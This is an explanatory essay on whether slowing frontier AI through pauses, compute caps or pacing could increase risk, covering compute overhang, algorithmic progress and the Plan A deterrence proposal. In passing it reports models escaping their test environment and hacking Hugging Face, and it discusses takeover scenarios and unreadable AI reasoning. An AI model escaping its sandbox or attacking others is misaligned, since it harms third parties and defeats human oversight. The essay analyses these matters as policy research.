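# How slowing frontier AI could increase risk, and how defenders of slowing it reply

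## What does it mean to say that slowing AI could make it more dangerous?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many researchers, including some at those companies, fear that later models could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because their developers lose control of them. One response is a slowdown, which means any deliberate measure that delays the arrival of frontier capabilities.

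Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose slowing it, mainly because they think a slowdown could make a catastrophe more likely, and less because it might cost money or delay useful products. Computing power might accumulate under a limit and produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities once the limit ended. Safety researchers might run out of new models to learn from. The work might move to less careful rivals or secret projects, and companies might rush to finish training before the rules took effect. Defenders of slowing reply that these dangers are smaller than the one a slowdown would reduce, or that a better-designed slowdown would avoid them.

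### Training, running and copying models

Developers produce a model in a training run, during which a program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it also takes computing power. A rule may limit one without limiting the other. For example, a company that may not train a larger model can still run its present one on more chips or let it work longer on each problem.

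Regulators can measure training compute. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, reasoned that a pause could apply to every training run above some compute threshold, because most researchers thought compute was a good proxy for a model's power. But algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold less reliable over time. Improved methods give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute, so stronger models can fall below a threshold that hasn't changed.

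Capability also spreads by copying. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, so later rules have little effect on copies already in circulation. A trailing developer can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to gain part of a leader's capability without repeating all of the leader's work.

Slowdowns come in several forms. A pause temporarily stops all development of more capable models. A compute cap sets a legal or agreed limit on the compute used in any one training run. A research compute cap limits the share of a company's total compute that may go to developing better AI, and small experiments count toward that limit. Under a waiting period, developers may not use a newly trained model to develop more capable models until a set time has passed. "Pacing", a term that became popular in 2026, covers looser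 arrangements in which developers keep training but spend longer on testing and safeguards.

### One risk against another

The idea that a safety measure can backfire is much older than AI policy. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies from medicine and environmental protection in which efforts to reduce one danger created another, as when a medical treatment causes side effects. This is called a risk-risk tradeoff. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) restated the distinction between the target risk, which a measure aims to reduce, and countervailing risks, which it increases.

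The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the same idea to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and demands regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) objects that this rule gives no direction, because strict regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks, so the principle forbids every option. Applied to AI, the objection implies that neither side can make its case just by pointing out that nobody has proved frontier AI safe, or that nobody has proved a slowdown safe. It doesn't apply to supporters of a slowdown who estimate the danger on each side and conclude that slowing is less dangerous.

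The existence of tradeoffs is not an argument against regulation. Wiener thought it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation had done more good than harm, and he warned that some claims about countervailing risks were exaggerated. He complained that regulators overlook side effects for predictable reasons: each agency focuses on its own specialty, vocal interest groups distort the agenda, and studying side effects takes time and money. He wanted regulators to maximize the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in other risks.

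### Three claims that people run together

That aim fits into a line of arithmetic. Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk it is aimed at by an amount *B* and raises other risks by an amount *C*. Its net benefit is *B* − *C*. Critics of slowdowns may then be making any of these claims:

- **Net harm.** The slowdown raises total risk, because *C* is larger than *B*.
- **Smaller benefit.** The slowdown lowers total risk by less than its supporters think, because they left out *C* or set *B* too high.
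- **Wrong design.** Some other form of slowdown would give a larger *B* − *C*.

Airbags show why evidence that a safety measure helps less than it appears to does not establish net harm. According to figures from the American road-safety regulator that Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by 1997. The deaths offset about a fifth of the lives saved, so counting only the lives saved greatly overstated the benefit. But the airbags had still saved 132 more people than they had killed, and proving net harm would have required more than 164 deaths. The figures did support a complaint about design. Making the airbags less forceful would save some children but lead to the deaths of some adults, whereas a "smart" airbag, in Wiener's account, could protect both groups better.

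The August 2023 online essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes between an AI pause that helps less than expected and one that does net harm. An overhang is computing power or know-how that accumulates while a limit holds and that developers can apply quickly once it ends. Suppose that a three-year pause ends in a burst of training that recovers two of the three years. The pause has still delayed AI by one year, which is a smaller benefit than three. It does net harm only if the gradual progress that the burst replaced would also have done more for safety than everything people did with the extra time. According to the essay, a critic who claims net harm has to believe that most progress on making AI safe will come from studying models close to superhuman ability, and that the rebound is fast enough to leave researchers further behind, at the same level of capability, than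 they would have been with no pause.

The essay also recommends starting from the presumption that slowing AI would not do net harm, because a side effect seldom outweighs the main effect. That is reasonable, but as the essay concedes, it cannot replace examining the mechanism. Two other objections on its list, that campaigning for a pause would be bad publicity and that the effort would do more good elsewhere, are not about whether slowing is dangerous. Both could be right even if the pause itself would make everyone safer.

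### What an argument for net harm has to supply

An argument that slowing AI could make it more dangerous has to compare the slowdown with what would happen without it. Wiener gives the example of workers who strip asbestos out of buildings. The risk added by the clean-up is the difference between the danger of that job and the danger of the work they would otherwise be doing. Likewise, if a government would have run a secret AI programme anyway, a critic can blame the slowdown only for what it added, such as making the programme larger or more hurried. Wiener admits that what would have happened under different regulation is hard to model and test. Forecasts about AI face the further difficulty that neither course of events has happened yet.

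The claim also needs a policy that specifies who is bound, what is limited, how long the limit lasts, and how it ends. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Research on making existing systems safer and more accurate would continue. But the proposal set no maximum length and did not describe how training would resume, the detail that matters most to anyone worried about a sudden jump in capabilities.

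Whether an objection to a pause holds can depend on how long the pause lasts. When critics asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. This may have been right, but it does not justify a five-year pause. Similarly, evidence that a five-year pause would give a rival the lead does not show that a six-month pause would.

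Finally, the critic must state every step by which the measure would cause the harm. A critic who says that researchers would move abroad must also argue that enough of them would move to speed up a foreign developer, that this developer would take less care than the one they left, and that its model would arrive early enough, or with weak enough safeguards, to raise the chance of a catastrophe. A defender of slowing may accept the first step and dispute any of the others.

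### How the debate developed

The open letter of 22 March 2023 brought the question to wide public attention. By 5 May, the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a week of debate on whether to pause AI. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do more harm than good because it would worsen safety research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4, make a sudden leap in capability more likely, and push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Her argument was mainly against the kind of pause governments would realistically adopt, which she expected to leave out some countries, let chips keep improving, and end abruptly or haphazardly. She thought a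 truly global pause would be dangerous too, because the power needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

By 2026, people inside AI companies were discussing whether to slow AI. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, 2026, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition put pressure on each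 company and country not to slow down alone.

The signatories asked for American support for an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that pacing AI development would require. This request was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported the letter for CNN as an appeal to slow the pace of development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who endorsed the letter, credited its broad support partly to the narrower request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to intervene had come. For the same reason, the signatures are evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but weaker evidence that those insiders think slowing now would reduce risk.

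On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do once it was more capable. He still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones to come. But he thought researchers could learn so much from the 2026 models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thus shared Belrose's premise that safety research needs capable models to study, but he used it to argue for slowing now that models were several generations further on.

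He added that pacing does not mean halting. His plan started with outside evaluators working within each company, then moved to coordination among companies and finally among governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step allows others to check what Anthropic does but does not slow anything by itself.

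On 30 November he followed with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again favoured slowing but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons why it is undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first is an argument that a pause would add danger. The second is that waiting would delay the benefits, and the third, if correct, makes *B* smaller without making *C* larger.

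Two days later, Mowshowitz interpreted the worry about authoritarian states as being about the United States or Anthropic pausing while China did not. He thought America's lead was large enough to make even that manageable. He also wanted Amodei to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party, and presumed that Amodei would still oppose it.

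## Would a pause store up computing power for a sudden jump?

A rule that stops AI developers from training larger models does not by itself stop chip makers from designing better chips, or data-centre companies from installing them. The computing power that builds up unused is a compute overhang, and the argument that it makes a pause dangerous has five premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving or accumulating during the pause.
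2. The limit ends suddenly.
3. Developers can use the extra compute at once.
4. Capability then jumps, instead of growing again at its earlier pace.
5. The jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

Each premise can be partly true, so the dispute is largely about degree. Chips may improve only a little during the pause, or developers may need two years to use the computing power that has piled up.

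Belrose expected chips to keep improving during any realistic pause. She thought this would be hard to change because GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use to train AI) have many other uses, from games to science. She feared a jump because it would skip the models in between, whereas gradual progress lets developers find and correct a fault in one model, then use that well-tested model to help check a slightly stronger one.

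The argument applies most directly to a cap on training compute. In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman noted that some other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of ideas, create no overhang.

### Training models and running them

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which programmers write software as capable as a person when the world already has enough computers to run vast numbers of copies, or to run them very fast. The sudden change comes from running the software, and it can happen whenever software lags behind hardware, even without regulation. In debates about a pause, "overhang" usually refers instead to training, where developers could have trained a much larger model but a rule prevented them.

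According to a reader's comment on Stein-Perlman's essay, training GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 GPUs, but running one copy takes about eight, so the chips that trained it could run about 1,250 copies. The gap widens as models grow. A model three times larger takes about nine times as much compute to train, because it also needs more data, but only three times as much to run.

An overhang in inference appears whenever a large training run finishes, with or without a pause, because the hardware used for training can then run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders want to halt the development of superhuman AI, makes this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

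A pause that covers only training would enlarge this inference overhang, since the number of chips would grow while the models stayed the same. But Belrose expected existing models to become more capable during the pause as hardware improved, because cheaper computing would let them generate and compare more ideas and check their own work. That would make the pause less complete and the jump at its end somewhat smaller.

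### How large would the backlog be?

Belrose assumed that the price-performance of GPUs, meaning the computing power that a dollar buys, would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. Over a three-year pause the improvement would be

2^(3/2.5) ≈ 2.3.

A developer that spent the same sum on a training run after the pause as before it would get 2.3 times the compute. If compute in the largest runs would have grown fivefold each year without a pause, the backlog would equal ln 2.3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.52 years, or about six months of ordinary scaling. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the developer would get 2.8 times the compute, and the backlog would still be only about eight months. Even a ten-year pause, which gives 16 times the compute on Belrose's figures, would store up less than two years of ordinary scaling.

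These small numbers depend on hardware spending staying level. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips instead kept growing fivefold each year, it would be 5³ = 125 times larger after three years. A training run that used the same share of it as before would also be 125 times larger, so developers would recover all three years of scaling. Better chips account for only a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of about 54 would have to come from buying far more chips while nobody is allowed to use them to train a larger model. Buyers would need some other reason, such as sales of inference, a government plan that calls for more data centres, or the hope of a head start when the limit ends.

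| During a three-year pause | Compute afterwards | Ordinary scaling stored up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays level, price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | 2.3 times | about 6 months |
| Chip stock grows 3 times a year | 27 times | about 2 years |
| Chip stock grows 4 times a year | 64 times | about 2.6 years |
| Chip stock grows 5 times a year | 125 times | 3 years |

The right-hand column again assumes that the largest runs ordinarily grow fivefold a year. If they would have grown only threefold a year, the 2.3-fold backlog would equal nine months of growth.

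We can partly check the larger growth rates against recent building. According to Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030*, OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do about 1.3 times as much arithmetic per watt each year, so OpenAI's computing power probably grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI was one of the fastest-growing buyers, during a boom and with no pause in force. Fivefold annual growth therefore looks high for the whole world's stock of computing power during a pause, unless governments encouraged the building.

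Some estimates are much larger. A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that a three-year pause would multiply the compute a given sum could buy by 64, because Nvidia would release three generations of chips, each four times better than the last. The reader then multiplied this by another 64 for better methods and by eight for higher spending, and arrived at about 32,000. But the two graphics cards behind the fourfold figure came out about two years apart, so three years would cover only one and a half generations, which reduces the first factor from 64 to eight. The factor for methods is an algorithmic overhang, which could arise even if no new chips were built. The reader's factor for spending depends on companies' willingness to pay for a single run doubling every year, even while they are not allowed to carry one out.

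### Catching up, or resuming at the old pace

More compute does not automatically produce the model that developers would have had without the pause. Stein-Perlman described two simplified models of progress after a pause. In the catch-up model, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed. In the resumption model, progress resumes where it stopped, at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything afterwards by two years.

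Let *F*(*T*) be the capability that developers would reach *T* years from now without a pause, and let a pause begin now and last *p* years. Once developers have used up any overhang, their capability is

*F*(*T* − (1 − *c*)*p*),

where *c* is the share of the lost time that they recover. Full catch-up means *c* = 1, and pure resumption means *c* = 0. If compute were all that mattered, the smallest backlog in the table would give *c* ≈ 1/6 and the largest would give *c* = 1. Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie between his two models but did not know where.

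One reason to expect that developers would not fully catch up after a pause is that they would have missed the experience of building intermediate models. He reasoned that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. He suggested asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it with the same compute in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, a good part of GPT-4's ability came from what people learned in the intervening years, which money and chips alone could not have replaced.

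Stronger models also help developers make further progress, because they bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and speed up research itself. A pause weakens all of these effects, so developers fall behind in more than compute. How much it weakens them depends on the rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that the American government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Under such a rule, companies would keep their income and therefore their reason to buy chips. A pause designed to be affordable for the industry would thus store up more compute than one that hurt it.

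A pause may also reduce the supply of computing power. According to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, it would lower demand for chips, for the tools that support large training runs, and for staff. The essay adds that many projects consist of steps that people must complete in order, and it cites the chip shortage of the time as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom. Readers replied that Nvidia also sold chips for video games, that demand for running existing models would keep rising, and that existing commitments would protect hardware research for several years. The point about games is weaker now that gamers buy a smaller share of Nvidia's output. Existing commitments would protect research during a short pause, but a short pause would also store up little computing power. Over a longer pause, the demand for running existing models matters most.

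None of this leads to a jump unless the cap ends abruptly or developers evade it. A stable cap that nobody could evade would keep the extra compute out of training. Stein-Perlman listed several ways a cap might end suddenly. It could expire without renewal, end when a condition written into the law is met, or be struck down in court. A government could also repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", a shock at what a rival had achieved. He considered a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

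### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies. He looked for a clear trend, followed by a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he asked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

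The land speed record came closest to such a jump. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work, and apart from one new record in 1947, it did not resume until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime because air forces wanted jets. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Heninger suspected that somebody would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

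The graph for optical cables looked even more like an overhang, but the cause lay in the technology itself. One generation of cable required three simultaneous changes, whereas most earlier generations had required only one, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow periods, when an old design neared its limits, and fast ones, when a new design replaced it. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology that could otherwise have advanced.

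American Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, is an example of a ban that was later repealed. During those years American industry became more efficient and other countries kept making alcohol, so the cost of producing it in America might have dropped sharply after repeal. Heninger could not find comparable cost data, but he found that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. This evidence is indirect, since the Depression had also left people with less to spend.

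His last comparison was with nuclear power, which was becoming cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules expect them to cut construction costs by perhaps a factor of ten. Extending the old trend to the present would imply a factor of a million, which nobody predicts.

Heninger knew of no good example of overhang. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban, if the ban ended at all. He still considered an overhang plausible enough to worry about. He offered three explanations for the lack of cases. First, governments rarely remove a restriction completely. For example, when American scientists' 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments ended, strict guidelines replaced it. Second, a ban drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return quickly. Third, when a banned technology accounts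 for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly during the ban.

Heninger's finding counts against treating a jump as the default, but it does not show how often jumps occur. That would require knowing how many of the technologies went through an externally imposed pause that was later fully lifted, while their inputs kept improving. The study does not include that count, and the number may be very small. Readers later proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as another case, because the American fleet grew enormously after they lapsed. Heninger looked into it and decided that the tonnage data were too unreliable. A war was also under way, which would have led to rapid shipbuilding with or without the treaties.

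A more direct objection is that AI depends on compute far more than most technologies depend on any one input. Researchers have often improved on earlier results soon after better hardware allowed larger experiments. The land speed record, the one partial match, also depended heavily on a single input, the engine. But racing cars were a negligible part of the jet engine market, so a halt in record attempts did not slow engine development. AI developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips, and a halt in training could reduce those orders, though this again depends largely on whether inference sales would sustain them.

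### Would a jump be worse than steady progress?

Suppose AI capability has ten steps. Without a pause, developers climb one step a year. With a pause, they stay at the bottom for nine years and climb all ten steps in the tenth year. If only the tenth step is dangerous, steady progress gives people nine years to work with increasingly strong but safe models, while the pause gives them less than one. If the second step is already dangerous, steady progress reaches it in two years, while the pause delays it until the tenth year. As *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out, the case for steady progress depends on knowing roughly where the danger starts and on developers climbing all ten steps in the final year.

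Stein-Perlman thought it especially bad to move fast through the capability levels just below very dangerous models. By then researchers can see more clearly what the dangerous systems will look like, and governments and auditors may be readier to act, so an extra month is more useful. This is a good reason to fear a jump into that range. But if developers would take two years to cross it without a pause, and would also need two years to use up an overhang after one, the pause loses none of that time. The anonymous essay expresses doubt that they could use up the overhang in months, which they would have to do for the pause to cause net harm. That doubt is more convincing for chips still waiting for buildings and power than for a working data centre, which its owner could switch from serving customers to training, perhaps after improving the links between its chips.

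MIRI disputes that steady growth in compute would keep capability growing steadily. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was quick on the evolutionary timescale, and industrialisation was quicker still; other animals had no time to adapt to either. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computing power to run but might still be clever enough to discover more efficient algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. In that scenario, using all the available hardware at every stage would not have prevented the leap.

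This is a strong reply to people who want to race to avoid an overhang, but a weaker one to people who want to avoid adding to an overhang. If AIs can cross a threshold and then improve their successors quickly, more chips would let them do it faster. An overhang could therefore make the leap worse, even though avoiding one would not prevent it. MIRI also argues that releasing ever-smarter models as early as possible does not teach people how to make AI care about what its designers want. How much safety research depends on newer models is a separate question.

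### Lifting the limit in stages

Even if the premises about hardware are all correct, defenders of a pause can reply that the limit need not end all at once. Stein-Perlman recommended planning from the start for what follows a cap, ideally a gradually rising ceiling or a system in which auditors test models during training. Belrose replied that even a gradual phase-out would let the compute legally available for training grow faster than it would have without the pause. She also expected pressure from foreign competitors to make a gradual schedule hard to keep.

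Her objection is more serious the larger the backlog is. Suppose the chip stock keeps growing at its ordinary rate, fivefold a year, and regulators want to release the backlog over three years. With a backlog of 2.3, they would need to raise the ceiling by a factor of about 6.6 each year, which is only a little faster than ordinary growth. With a backlog of 125, they would need to raise it by a factor of 25 each year. They could instead raise it fivefold a year, but then it would only keep pace with the chip stock, and the unused compute would stay at 125 times what the rule allowed. A gradual schedule would control the speed of progress while it held, but a collapse at any point would still release the whole backlog.

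### A plan that stores up compute on purpose

The most detailed plan for managing such a ceiling is "Plan A" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superhuman AI from about 2030 to 2040 by agreeing to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own successors faster and faster. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, place nearly all chips in data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and the same rate.

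The stock of compute keeps growing during a slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* warns that international agreements could produce "dry tinder", including a great deal of compute not used to advance capabilities, which could feed a very fast takeoff if an agreement dissolved. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the paper, put the surplus at ten or even a hundred times the compute that developers would otherwise have had. The group therefore agrees with critics of its proposed slowdown about this mechanism, at least for a long international agreement. It worries less about a slowdown by the United States alone, which it expects could last only about a year before China caught up.

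In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought calculates what the surplus could do. Under Plan A the stock of compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which is the fivefold annual growth in the last row of the table, and more slowly after that. It is about 100 times larger by 2033, and about 100 times larger again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would run 5² = 25 times faster than in 2030, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the agreement failed in 2040, the explosion would run 5⁴ ≈ 600 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day. The 2040 figure assumes that the estimated ratio holds across four factors of ten, which nobody has tested. The two-week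 figure is already alarming, and it assumes the ratio holds across only two.

How much danger stored compute adds depends on how much danger there would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid explosion, the stored compute could remove that protection. So someone who is relatively optimistic about AI has more reason to fear an overhang than a pessimist does.

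Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada, within America's reach. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If China detects that the United States has broken the agreement, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres, and the United States can do the same to China. Placing the data centres in third countries is meant to let either side destroy them without bloodshed or a wider war. Kokotajlo wants the destruction to leave a situation like the one before the agreement, without the compute built since.

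The threat has to work very quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to notice a violation may be too late. Forethought adds that the violator could copy its improved model elsewhere before losing its data centres. The violator could also prepare military defences or secretly disable the mechanism that shuts down its chips.

Forethought is most worried that the injured country would not carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. The same reasoning here would lead China to leave American data centres alone for fear of losing its own, so an American violation would go unpunished. China would also hesitate because mutual destruction would leave it further behind. In the scenario, it owns a little more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. But both countries keep some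 chips in storage beyond the other's reach, in the proportions that held before the agreement, so after mutual destruction China would have only about a tenth as much as the United States. Destroying data centres would also not be enough, because a country with intact chip factories and robots could rebuild quickly. Plan A therefore exposes those to destruction as well, so carrying out the threat could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

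Forethought suggests that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems might bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable but leave people less chance to correct a false alarm. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan describes the stalemate over compute in detail but provides no procedures for making decisions. A threat that depends on quick and certain punishment needs at least a procedure for deciding whether a violation has taken place.

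### Limiting the chips themselves

A slowdown could instead prevent the backlog from forming. One reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* preferred to delay chip factories, arguing that five lost years of factory construction would take longer to make up than lost work on software. Forethought proposes a ban on building new data centres and chip factories, while developers improve AI slowly through better methods. If such an agreement broke down, the compute available for a race would be close to what it was when the agreement began. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply could, on their own, provide 15 to 30 extra years in many cases.

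Limiting chip production also has drawbacks for safety. Forethought accepts that gaining capability from more compute is probably safer than gaining it from new methods. When compute is scarce, developers have more reason to use smaller models that reason in internal signals people cannot read, instead of large models that reason in readable language. New methods also spread to hidden projects more easily than chips do. A limit on production would restrict hardware for many uses besides frontier AI, so Belrose expected it to be harder to enact than a limit on training.

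Forethought was unsure which approach was safer but leaned towards limiting chips first, because that choice is easier to reverse. If improving the methods proved too dangerous, governments could still allow more data centres, though building them would take time. If a plan based on abundant compute proved unstable, governments would have to persuade owners to destroy data centres and factories already running.

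## Do algorithms keep improving when training compute is capped?

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed compute cap permits a stronger model each year. The speed of that progress determines how long the cap remains useful. It also affects how much capabilities jump when the cap ends, since developers could then use better methods on the chips accumulated while it was in place.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

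Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that needs half as much as its predecessor has a compute-equivalent gain of two. A training run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by all such gains since some starting date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes roughly 11-fold annual growth in effective compute to three factors: each year, chips do about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar, investment in them grows about 2.5-fold, and methods become about three times as efficient. A fixed cap on training compute stops the first two factors from enlarging training runs but leaves the third, so on these figures effective compute would still triple every year.

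Suppose a model needs *k* times as much compute as the cap allows, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year. The model will fit under the cap after

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

For a model that needs ten times the cap today, the waiting time depends heavily on *g*:

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time until the model fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
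| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The rate of three times a year comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of past language models in 2024. *From AGI to ASI* cites a later estimate of about six for modern models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, puts the published estimates at three to 60, citing work by Ho and by Aaron Scher. A rate of 16 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

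Even a single estimate can be very uncertain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 37. At the low end, the model in the example fits under the cap after three and a half years, and at the high end after less than eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how much capability rises each year at a fixed compute budget, which is closer to the situation under a cap. Its direct comparisons range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

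It is hard to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, partly because the models with the most compute also tend to use the newest methods. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the measured total gain from algorithms by about a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues' total was a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. A tenth of that total over the same period is still a doubling every year.

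### Thirty-six innovations and two hypothetical caps

Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them, so a strict enough cap might slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025) checked this against history in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Both were leading open-weight models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. The list ranges from the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, to techniques for spreading one training run over thousands of chips.

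For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. Where the paper gave the number and type of chips, he also recorded their maximum combined speed. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because most of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested in a short trial. Some of those trials still needed a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100 chips.

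Barnett then applied two hypothetical caps. The first limited the total operations for an innovation to what OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The second limited the hardware to eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Each cap would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The result is an average over about ten years, during which research came to use much more compute. Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, the compute used for each one grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The paper's appendix lists eight innovations from 2024, all of which took more operations than GPT-2's training, and seven of which took over thirty times as many. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations,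 and for none of those from 2024, so the result for the eight-chip cap leaves out the most recent work. If the trends continue, he expects a typical innovation in 2028 to take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research by then, although it would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

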